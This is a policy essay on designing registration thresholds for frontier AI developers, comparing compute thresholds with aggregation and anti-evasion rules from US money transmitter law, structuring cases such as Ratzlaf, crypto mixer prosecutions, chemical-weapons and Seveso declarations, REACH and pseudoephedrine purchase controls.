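Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. There was too little public information to tell whether another 22 models passed 10^25. The number of models above each threshold must have grown since, given how fast training compute has been rising.

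Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts leave out many fine-tuned versions and lesser-known models.

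These totals matter most for a law that requires something for each model, as the EU does with its notice. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for the most advanced models since August 2, 2026. New York registers companies, and far fewer than 200 companies would produce 200 models. A drafter who wants to register developers and ask little else of them can therefore set a lower threshold than one who wants a report on every model.

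Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. On their median forecast, it would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the office's workload would hardly change. But if the largest run grows from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 would no longer have to register, although its model is as capable as before. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

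### Stopping just short

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below a compute threshold. The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from labour law. Many French employment rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. They compared this pattern with the smooth spread of sizes their model predicted without the rules, and calculated from the difference that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The cost to the economy was about 3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate, and 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

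A cost of that size was enough to make managers stop hiring, even though that is a real sacrifice for a growing business. Stopping a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations is a much smaller sacrifice. Heim and Koessler are right that cutting compute weakens a model, but a 5 percent cut weakens it very little. Outsiders would also struggle to notice the cut. They can see how many people a French firm employs, but estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to distinguish 9.5 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26.

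There are two fairly simple remedies. The law can set a lower threshold for a light registration duty than for the expensive duties, since nobody would weaken a model to avoid a short form. It can also add up all the training a company does in a year. A developer with five models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would then have a total of 4.5 × 10^26, and training each model with slightly fewer operations would not keep it off the register.

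### Who may change the number, and in which direction

If a threshold will become outdated, someone needs the power to change it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same danger now takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more start-ups and academics can train capable models and would have to comply. Cheaper hardware strengthens only the argument for raising it. US export officials likewise had to keep raising their old limits on supercomputers as ordinary machines got faster.

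The EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold and tells it to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but does not address the possibility that one may justify raising the threshold and the other lowering it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. bill that never became law, would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes at least every two years, based on whether models could pose chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks. That is the right question, but the old definition would have stayed in force until Congress passed another law.

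The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

A threshold that the Under Secretary can raise but not lower suits a drafter whose main worry is the burden on small firms. Inflation and cheaper chips will push more companies over any fixed threshold. If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the chips for 10^26 operations will cost about a fifth as much in four years, and a modest company with a harmless model may then cross the threshold by accident. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold to exempt that company. Firms below the threshold can also plan investment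 more easily because they know that no official can lower it to include them.

The rule does not address the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations when the Act comes into force. On Ho's best guess, it takes 2 × 10^24 by the first review two years later, and every new developer who acquires it is far below the threshold. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the developers who present catastrophic risk, and to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If that level is below the current threshold, the Under Secretary can only leave the threshold unchanged and publish a determination that no increase is warranted.

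The sponsors could answer that a given capability may become less dangerous as defences improve, so the threshold need not fall as fast as the compute requirement. Heim and Koessler also make this point, and there is a little evidence for it. Polls in June and September 2026, reported by Epoch AI, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents. But the polls were only three months apart, and they provide no evidence about biological weapons. They are a reason to let officials leave the threshold where it is, but hardly to forbid them from lowering it.

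Changing "increase" to "adjust" in the bill would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it. As efficiency gradually improves, a cut from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations might keep the right companies on the register. A lower threshold would not help much with a firm that copies a skill using 10^24 operations, since thousands of harmless firms may use that much too.

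## Registering an activity with no minimum size: money transmitters

If drafters can't find a size threshold that separates dangerous firms from harmless ones, they can require everyone who does a certain activity to register. US law has done this since the end of 2001 for businesses that send money on behalf of other people. These businesses must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects financial reports and searches them for signs of money laundering.

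In 1999 FinCEN grouped several trades outside banking into one category, money services businesses, and required some of them to register. Under the current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a currency dealer, cheque casher or seller of money orders falls into the category only if it handles more than $1,000 for any one person on any day. There is no minimum for a money transmitter, which accepts money from one person and passes it on to another person or place "by any means". Someone in Chicago who takes $42 from a neighbour, keeps $2 and has a cousin in Manila pay out the rest is a money transmitter.

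The $1,000 test measures the largest sum that one customer moves in a day, which is a poor guide to the size of the business. A shop that cashes a $900 cheque for each of 500 customers in a day handles $450,000 and does not meet the test. But a shop that cashes two $600 cheques for one customer on the same day does, because the rule adds up each customer's transactions over the day.

Transmitters are probably treated more strictly because they make money available in another country without anyone carrying it there. A cheque casher gives cash to somebody at the counter, and many grocers do this as a favour to regular customers. A sender can also break a large sum into many small transfers at little cost, and could keep each one below any minimum. Setting no minimum avoids most arguments about measurement too, since officials don't have to choose a period or add up transfers.

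### Keeping the crowd manageable

This definition would otherwise cover many everyday transactions, so FinCEN wrote a long list of exceptions. They cover banks, firms that the securities and commodities regulators already supervise, companies that only provide the communications or network that a transmitter uses, payment processors that settle bills by agreement with the seller, and armoured-car firms. They also cover businesses that move money only as an integral part of selling something else, such as an escrow company that holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. An individual who sends money for others is exempt if they do so infrequently and not for profit. Both conditions must hold, so this exemption does not cover the neighbour who keeps $2.

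The exemption for agents does the most to shorten the list of registrants, because large transmitters mostly reach the public through other people's shops. Under eCFR's *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, a business that counts as a money services business only because it acts as an agent for another does not have to register. The rule gives the example of a supermarket that sells money orders for one company and sends transfers for another. The supermarket has to register only if it also cashes cheques or exchanges currency on its own account, for more than $1,000 for one person in a day.

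The company that the agents work for, the principal, registers and keeps a list of them. For each agent the list must give, among other things:

- its name, address and telephone number, and the services it provides
- the months in the past year in which it handled more than $100,000 of the principal's business
- the bank where it keeps the money
- the number of its own branches or subagents

The principal revises the list every January. According to FinCEN's *Money Services Business (MSB) Agent List*, the principal does not file it, but must keep it at a US location named on the registration form and show it on request. An official who wants to know whether a particular corner shop sends money abroad therefore has to ask the principals. That made sense when the lists were on paper, but a drafter today could ask principals to upload them without losing anything.

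The arrangement works because a principal already needs to know its agents to collect the money they take in. Each agent must still run its own anti-money-laundering programme, although it may agree with the principal on who writes the procedures. New York likewise requires incident reports from AI developers that do not have to register, but no principal keeps a list of those developers.

### Who signs the form, and what happens if nobody does

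A new money services business has 180 days to register and must renew every two years. It must register again early if its number of agents grows by more than half, or if more than 10 percent of its equity or voting power changes hands and it does not report such transfers to the securities regulator. The U.S. Code's *Registration of Money Transmitting Businesses* requires the names of owners, directors and officers, the business's bank, and an estimate of its volume in the coming year. New York's AI form has no equivalent of the volume estimate.

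The money rules also resolve a question that New York left open about firm E, the three separately owned firms that trained one model under one contract. Everyone who owns or controls a money services business is responsible for registering it. The owners can agree that one of them will file the single form, but all of them remain liable if that one doesn't file.

The rules for prepaid cards come even closer to E's situation, because several unrelated companies often run a card programme together. The participants must choose one of them to register as the "provider". If none registers, the provider is whichever company has "principal oversight and control", and the rule lists signs of this, such as organising the programme, setting its terms and choosing the other participants. A similar clause in an AI statute would give E's partners a strong reason to choose a provider, and give officials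 a company to pursue if they did not.

The penalty for failing to register is $5,000 a day, five times New York's daily penalty for AI developers with over $500 million in revenue. It would ruin a shop that sends a few thousand dollars a week. Under a separate criminal statute, running a money transmitting business without registering is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute also covers transmitters who lack a licence their state requires, and since 2001 not knowing about that requirement has been no defence.

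Between 25,000 and 30,000 businesses have been on FinCEN's register in recent years, but nobody has a good count of how many should be. In the mid-2000s officials estimated that there were about 200,000 money services businesses, and the register then held well under a quarter of that number. The estimate included agents, most of whom had no duty to register, so the gap does not show how many businesses were evading registration. A register that leaves out agents is hard to check against any outside count, because outsiders cannot easily tell an agent from a business working for itself. The Internal Revenue Service examines these businesses whether or not they have registered, as the Federal Register (2011) describes, but it has to find the unregistered ones first.

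### Adding up a day's cash, and the ban on structuring

When everyone in a line of business must register, whatever their size, nobody can avoid registering by splitting the business up. Splitting does matter under the related rule on cash reports, which requires banks and other financial institutions to report any cash transaction above $10,000. They must add together transactions that they know to be by or for the same person on the same business day, including those at different branches. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers one report for $12,000. If the customer makes the second deposit at another bank or on the next business day, this rule requires no report.

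Congress dealt with that gap in 1986 by banning structuring. The regulations' definition covers transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the customer's purpose is to evade the report. The aggregation rule, by contrast, covers only transactions at one bank in one day and depends only on facts the bank can see. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the offence accompanies another federal crime or a pattern of illegal activity above $100,000 in a year.

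The ban applies to avoiding transaction reports but not to avoiding registration, so a cheque casher who never goes above $1,000 for any customer, purely to stay off the register, does not break it.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's cheques

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino one evening in October 1988. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks had to report too, he bought cheques for $9,500 at one bank after another and paid off $76,000 of the debt.

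A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. The trial judge had told the jurors that the government must prove he knew about the banks' reporting duty and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was itself a crime. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The section that banned structuring required a purpose to evade the report, but the section that set the punishment applied to anyone "willfully violating" the ban. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that "willfully" must add a further requirement, that the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

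The majority also doubted that structuring was obviously wicked. A small trader, it said, might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because one larger deposit could bring on a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates the transaction, and so can hardly complain of a lack of warning.

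After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases because agents in finished investigations had usually not collected evidence of what the suspects knew about the structuring law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Courts also applied the ruling to past convictions, and many convicted defendants filed petitions. Justice Ginsburg had remarked that Congress could remove the requirement, and Congress did so just over eight months after the ruling by giving the structuring ban its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that a defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

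### Stating intent in a registration law

Ratzlaf went free because the general penalty, written in 1970, and the ban, written in 1986, required different states of mind. A drafter who adds an evasion clause to an existing statute should therefore put both the required state of mind and the penalty in that clause, and check whether a general penalty section elsewhere adds another condition.

Ordinary failure to register need not require intent if the penalty is a modest civil one. Intent matters for the evasion offence, which for an AI law might read: "No person may divide training among models, companies or periods for the purpose of avoiding registration." Requiring proof that the defendant knew this was illegal would hinder enforcement less than it did in Ratzlaf's case, because the companies concerned employ lawyers. Purpose would be harder to prove. Developers have good engineering reasons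 to train in stages, and E's three firms may have pooled their machines simply because none had enough. Without an internal message that mentions the threshold, a jury would have little evidence of purpose. An aggregation rule applies whatever the motive, so it should cover the routine cases, with the evasion clause kept for arrangements that the drafter did not foresee.

The drafter also has to say whether deliberately staying below the threshold counts as evasion. The cash definition is broad enough to cover a single deposit below $10,000 if the customer chose the amount to avoid a report. If an AI law copied that wording, it could become an offence to end a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to stay below the threshold. It would be odd for a safety law to punish a developer for training a smaller model, and a clause that covers only dividing the work avoids this.

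The purpose test also has a drawback, because it made the trader who deposits $9,500 twice a week a criminal again in 1994. Over the next two decades, the Internal Revenue Service seized money from many small businesses because of their deposit patterns. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that about nine in ten of the seizures it could assess involved legally earned money. In 2019 Congress responded by limiting such seizures to money from an illegal source, or money that someone structured to hide another crime. Prosecutors now seem to use the offence rarely. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, from a research centre that compiles federal enforcement records, shows four convictions for fiscal year 2026, though the count may leave out cases in which structuring was a secondary charge.

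### Businesses abroad and virtual currency

Until 2011, a business needed a physical presence in the United States, such as an agent or a branch, to count as a money services business. The internet made that easy to avoid. In July 2011 FinCEN extended the definition to a person "wherever located" who does business in one of the listed trades "wholly or in substantial part within the United States". Whether a foreign firm meets this test depends on the facts, mainly whether people in the United States use its service. A foreign firm must also name a US resident who has agreed to accept legal papers for it and state where in the United States it keeps its registration records. New York's AI law applies to foreign developers in a similar way.

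The definition already included "other value that substitutes for currency", which could cover bitcoin. FinCEN's guidance of March 2013 divided the people involved into users, exchangers and administrators. Users, who buy virtual currency to spend on goods or services, do not have to register. Exchangers must register because they trade virtual currency for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business. Administrators, who issue a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation, must also register.

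Because there is no minimum size, one person can be an exchanger who must register. Eric Powers, a Californian, advertised online that he would buy and sell bitcoin. Without registering, he completed over 1,700 transactions, many of them in person and for cash. More than 200 involved over $10,000 in cash, and he filed no reports on them. In April 2019 FinCEN fined him $35,000, its first penalty against an exchanger of this kind, and he agreed to leave the business.

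BTC-e was at the other extreme, a foreign exchange with hundreds of thousands of customers worldwide. FinCEN found that customers in the United States had used it for at least 21,000 bitcoin transactions worth over $296 million. In July 2017 it imposed penalties of $110 million on the exchange and $12 million on Alexander Vinnik, a Russian it identified as an operator. Greek police arrested Vinnik that month, but the United States did not get custody of him until 2022. He pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in 2024 and returned to Russia in a prisoner swap the following year. The "wherever located" rule clearly required BTC-e to register, but officials could not have Vinnik arrested until he went on holiday to Greece.

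### Does a zero minimum make criminals of programmers?

Some programmers write software that lets people move virtual currency themselves. A "mixer", for example, pools many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily trace them, and the programmer who publishes it may never hold the coins. Critics of the money transmitter rules object that the definition covers transfers "by any means" and has no minimum size, so it can make such a programmer an unregistered transmitter, which is a felony. A hobbyist cannot use the small size of their activity as a defence.

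FinCEN's second guidance on virtual currency (2019) distinguished the person who starts a transfer from the business that executes it, and treated control over the money as central. Under the guidance, a company that holds customers' coins and can move them independently is a transmitter, but someone who supplies only the software, even software designed for anonymity, is not one at any size. A minimum size would not have helped the best-known defendants, since their software handled hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The dispute is over which conduct counts, and it would recur if a drafter tried to register AI developers by conduct, using words such as "provide" or "make available".

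The weakness in FinCEN's answer is that prosecutors do not have to follow it. The criminal statute has its own definition of money transmitting, and one clause applies to anyone in the business who knowingly moves criminal proceeds, registered or not. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the allegation that he failed to register and relied on the clause about criminal proceeds. The two developers of another mixing tool, Samourai Wallet, pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy and went to prison. Their lawyers had disclosed that, before the charges, FinCEN staff told prosecutors the tool probably did not make its developers money transmitters.

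These cases therefore show that a careful person can be unable to tell what the law covers when the regulator and the courts use different definitions of the same conduct. They don't show that a register without a minimum sends programmers to prison for a missing form. Later that August, the Justice Department tried to reassure developers by saying it would not bring new charges under the criminal-proceeds clause where software is truly decentralised and nobody else controls the users' money.

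(Operators who do take custody are in a different position. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported in September 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixing service that took in its customers' coins.)

Congress has not settled the matter. In 2025 the House voted 294–134 to pass the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which includes an exemption for developers who do not control other people's money. The Senate rejected a motion to take it up, 49–50, on September 15, 2026 (EconoTimes, November 2026). Democrats, banks, state law enforcers and even some crypto interests had criticised the final draft (Law360, *Crypto Bill Faces Wide Criticism Ahead Of Initial Vote*). In October FinCEN withdrew two of its own proposals, one on mixers and one on wallets that people control themselves (Pape 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto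 mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

Democrats then won both houses of Congress. PYMNTS's *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Crypto, Banks and Stablecoin Regulation* (2026) described that outcome as a threat to the industry's legislative plans. For now, developers rely on FinCEN's guidance and the Justice Department's charging policy, and a later administration could change both without a vote.

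## Adding up quantities that have been split: chemicals

Banks add up one person's cash transactions over one business day. Some laws on chemicals instead add up what is on one site, while the EU's REACH regulation adds up what one company makes or imports in a year, and US law on a common cold medicine adds up what one person buys in a month. The best evidence on how such rules perform comes from the cold medicine, because some US states tracked purchases while others required a prescription, and police counted illegal drug laboratories in all of them.

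### Counting by site: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in any quantity. Many of the chemicals that could go into them also have peaceful uses, so member states declare the factories that handle more than a set amount. Companies report to a national office, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the larger sites.

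The treaty sorts chemicals into lists called schedules. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires sites to declare these chemicals above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Inspections start at ten times those amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Sites must declare them above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start above 200 tonnes.

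The treaty is less consistent about what to add together. It counts by plant in some places and by site in others, so a company has to read each clause closely to know which applies. A site must declare if it has "one or more plants" that exceeded the threshold, a plant being roughly one production building. On that wording, a site with two plants that each make 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has nothing to declare, because neither plant passes 30 tonnes. According to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a *site* must declare if it produced more than 30 tonnes, so this one would have to declare its 40 tonnes. The treaty itself adds plants together for its inspection threshold. For chemicals on none of the lists, India's National Authority, which collects the country's declarations, gives a threshold of 200 tonnes across the whole site, or 30 tonnes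 at a single plant for certain kinds of chemical.

The rules on time are better. A Schedule 2 site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, so a single year below the threshold does not end its duty to declare. It must also declare if it expects to pass the threshold next year. If its plans change after the annual declaration, its government must report the extra activity at least five days before it begins. New York's AI law covers developers that intend to train a large model, but sets no such deadline for telling the state about a planned run.

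Member states also declare national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. Officials can compare what one country reports sending with what another reports receiving. An AI regulator could make a similar check if both the developer and the owner of the machines had to report the same training run.

### Adding fractions: the Seveso rule

In 1976 an accident at a factory near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread a toxic cloud over the surrounding towns. The EU directive named after the place, now in its third version (Seveso III), covers industrial sites where dangerous substances could cause a major accident. Above a lower threshold, the operator must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing accidents. Above an upper threshold, it must also produce a safety report and emergency plans.

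The directive, as LawPlayer reprints it, applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under one operator's control, including all its installations. The operator counts the largest quantity that is or is likely to be present at any one time. A site that receives a tonne of a substance every week and uses it within days may never hold more than two tonnes, although 52 tonnes pass through it in a year. This suits the directive's purpose, because keeping less on site limits how much can spill.

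Most hazardous sites hold several substances, each with its own threshold, and tonnes of one are not comparable with tonnes of another. The summation rule solves this by dividing each quantity by that substance's threshold and adding the fractions. If the total reaches 1, the directive covers the site. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a lower threshold of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a lower threshold of 50:

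6 ÷ 10 + 25 ÷ 50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The directive therefore covers the site, although neither substance alone would bring it in. The operator then repeats the sum with the upper thresholds, 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 for ammonia. That gives 0.24 + 0.125, or 0.365, so only the lower set of duties applies.

Operators do the calculation separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. For example, a site with 12 tonnes of bromine (0.6 of its threshold) and 2.5 tonnes of hydrogen (0.5) stays outside the directive. Bromine is poisonous and hydrogen is a fire risk, so operators do not add the two fractions.

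Without an exemption, an operator would have to count every drum and cylinder on the site. The directive lets the operator ignore a substance present at 2 percent of the threshold or less, which for chlorine is 200 kilograms. This applies only if the substance is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site, so a small tank next to the main chlorine store still counts.

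An AI law could add up fractions of thresholds in the same way where thresholds differ by kind of model. President Biden's revoked order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for biological ones. A lab with a general model trained on 6 × 10^25 operations and a biology model trained on 5 × 10^22 would have been under both, but its fractions, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to 1.1. The case for adding them is weaker than in a chemical works, where one fire can reach both tanks, but adding is still reasonable for a register, which exists to show who is working at that scale.

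Excluding runs of up to 2 percent of 10^26 operations, or 2 × 10^24, would spare developers from logging every small experiment. But it would also miss a distilled model that took 10^24 operations and copied a dangerous skill. Seveso's condition suggests ignoring a small run only if it does not get its abilities from a larger model.

A site rule has gaps. An operator can divide its stock between two distant sites, though this mostly serves the law's purpose by replacing one large hazard with two smaller ones. Two unrelated companies next door to each other, each with 6 tonnes of chlorine, also stay outside the directive, although a fence would not stop a cloud of gas. For AI, location is a poor guide to who is using the computers, because one data centre may serve hundreds of customers and one developer may train in several data centres.

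### Counting by company and year: REACH

Under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency once its combined EU production and imports of that substance reach one tonne a year. Production is added up across all the company's EU factories, so a company with four factories that each make 300 kilograms a year has 1.2 tonnes and must register.

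REACH applies its thresholds to each legal entity, however, and a corporate group may contain dozens of these. Three sister companies that each make 900 kilograms produce 2.7 tonnes between them, and none has to register. The same can happen at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, where REACH requires more data. One company with 12 tonnes must assess the substance's risks in a chemical safety report, while two sister companies with 6 tonnes each need not. Yet the agency does include the staff and turnover of linked companies when it decides whether a company is small enough to pay lower fees.

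The omission does less damage in REACH than it would in an AI register. REACH collects safety data on substances, and companies that register the same substance submit most of the data jointly, so the agency usually gets it even if one company doesn't register. Splitting also creates more work for companies, since every subsidiary above one tonne needs its own registration. An AI register lists companies, so if one is missing, no other company's filing makes up for it. New York's AI law has a similar omission, because it adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing.

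REACH cannot compel a manufacturer in Korea to register, so the duty falls on the EU companies that import from it. The manufacturer may instead appoint an "only representative", a person or company established in the EU that takes over the importers' duties. The representative registers the manufacturer's exports to the EU and must keep up-to-date records of quantities and customers. It has more responsibility than the agent a foreign money transmitter must name in the US to accept legal papers, because it is itself responsible for the duties and the authorities can penalise it.

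Suppose the Korean company sells 900 kilograms a year to each of ten European importers. Nine tonnes enter the EU, but no importer reaches one tonne, so nobody registers. If the company appointed a representative, a single registration would cover all nine tonnes. But appointment is voluntary, and this company has little reason to appoint one. Representatives mostly help manufacturers with larger customers, who would otherwise each have to register and would need to know what is in the product. A rule that used representatives to catch cases like this one would have to require them once a foreign producer's total passed some threshold.

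### Counting by buyer: pseudoephedrine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines. Small illegal laboratories in the United States also used it as the main ingredient in methamphetamine. The chief source on attempts to control it is *Drug Control* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to put these medicines behind the counter, and more than 30 others had passed laws by November 2005. A 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and required shops to check identification and log every sale. Police reported 24,155 laboratory incidents in 2004 and 6,951 in 2007. (An incident can be a working laboratory, a dump site, or a find of chemicals or glassware.) Federal, state and local officials attributed most of the decline to the restrictions.

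Then the number climbed again, to 15,314 in 2010. Officials blamed a simpler method that suited very small batches, and a practice known as smurfing, in which an organiser recruits people to buy the legal maximum and pools their purchases. The law limited how much each person could buy, but not the total that reached a laboratory. If ten people each buy 9 grams in a month, all ten are within the limit and the laboratory has 90 grams. To a shop assistant, each purchase looks like ordinary cold medicine for one customer. Recruits took part for the profit, since a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

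Many states responded by replacing paper logs with electronic tracking, which the medicine's manufacturers paid for. The main system linked shops across participating states and stopped any sale that would take the customer over the limit. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or one for every 36 that went through. Tracking could stop one person from exceeding the limit by visiting many shops, but it could not show that ten customers were buying for the same laboratory. It also relied on buyers showing genuine identification. In Tennessee, police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system had blocked only one transaction.

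Blocking excessive purchases also slowed investigations, officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO. Both states had earlier used systems that recorded these purchases but let them go ahead, which gave police a name and grounds for a warrant. Once the system refused the sales, the officers said, nobody went over the limit any more. A drafter who wants cloud companies to watch for large customers has the same choice between refusing an order and reporting it.

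Banking law punishes people who split transactions to avoid a report, but enforcing it still depends on somebody noticing that the transactions are connected. Oregon (from July 2006) and Mississippi (from July 2010) stopped relying on quantity limits and required a prescription for any amount of pseudoephedrine. Organisers could no longer send recruits to buy small amounts freely. This was closer to a licence than to registration, because a doctor had to approve the purchase.

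### Tracking against prescriptions

The two approaches look very different in GAO's figures for laboratory incidents, which come from Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) records. Washington, Oregon's neighbour, is included for comparison.

| State | Rule | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 784 | 880 | 1,006 |
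| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 182 | 960 | 937 | 321 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 43 | 17 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | Purchase limits, tracking from October 2011 | 962 | 240 | 70 | 46 | 33 |

Incidents nearly quadrupled in Tennessee and rose almost ninefold in Oklahoma between 2007 and 2011, but fell by two thirds in Mississippi between 2009 and 2011.

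Oregon is weaker evidence for the prescription rule than it first appears. Incidents there had already fallen 63 percent by 2005, before the rule, and the federal limits took effect in the same year as the rule. From 2005 to 2011, incidents fell 95 percent in Oregon and 94 percent in Washington, which required no prescription. Using a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico, GAO still linked the rule to a drop of over 90 percent, but it acknowledged that two other studies had found otherwise.

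Incidents also fell in Mississippi's neighbours, by more than half in Arkansas, Louisiana and Alabama between 2009 and 2011. Part of that fall may reflect less reporting. The DEA paid to clean up laboratories that police reported, but it had no money for this from February to October 2011, so police had less reason to report them. Missouri is a cleaner comparison, because some of its towns and counties required prescriptions while the rest of the state did not. Incidents fell by nearly half in the south-eastern area where most of those places were, while the state total rose 7 percent.

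Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, tried to estimate what would have happened in Mississippi without the law. They built an artificial Mississippi from a weighted mixture of other places, chosen to match the real one before the law. Over the two years after the law, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the artificial one. When the researchers repeated the exercise on every other state as if it had passed the law, none showed as large an effect.

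The estimate depends heavily on the mixture, which is almost entirely Tennessee, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia. The first three had many laboratories and rising or steady numbers, while Mississippi's other neighbors, where numbers were falling, got no weight. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 77 percent, but the Missouri comparison also suggests that it was real.

The price of methamphetamine did not change. A federal restriction on another ingredient had tripled prices in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues reasoned that a serious shortage would have raised them again. They concluded that prescription rules can close small laboratories without making the drug noticeably harder to get. The reason, according to police in both states cited in an exhibit submitted to the Oregon Legislature, is that imports from Mexico made up for whatever local production was lost.

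Closing the laboratories still helped, because they caught fire, poisoned houses and put children in danger. Mississippi officials counted 81 percent fewer children endangered by drugs in the rule's first year. But sales of the medicine in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 packs and prescriptions in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and nobody knows how many of the people who stopped buying it had wanted it for a cold. Some customers bought it in other states instead. People with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states over roughly ten months. Arkansas and Alabama then passed laws that stopped most Mississippi residents from buying it there without a prescription, in effect enforcing Mississippi's rule.

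Imports eventually displaced most domestic methamphetamine laboratories, which tracking had not managed to eliminate. DEA (2024) counted 60 laboratory seizures nationwide in 2023 and reported that nearly all the methamphetamine on sale came from Mexico. With so few laboratories left, the inconvenience of requiring a prescription was hard to justify. Representative Bill Post, who managed Oregon's repeal bill, said of the old rule that "It worked", according to Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021), but production had since moved. Oregon returned to the 3.6-gram and 9-gram limits, with electronic tracking, on January 1, 2022, according to CHPA (2021), the manufacturers' trade association. The Associated Press reported that Mississippi also dropped its prescription rule.

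Both sides can cite this evidence. The prescription rule was better than the purchase limit at closing laboratories, which was what legislators wanted it to do, but it could not reduce the supply of a drug that producers abroad could make in bulk. The second finding is more worrying for an AI register, because a model is far easier to move across a border than a shipment of drugs.

### Listing whole families

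Producers who lose access to one ingredient may also look for a substitute that the law does not yet list. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* describes this in Mexico, where traffickers moved from heavily restricted chemicals to less restricted ones. If officials list substances one at a time, producers may be able to replace each newly listed chemical with a closely related one.

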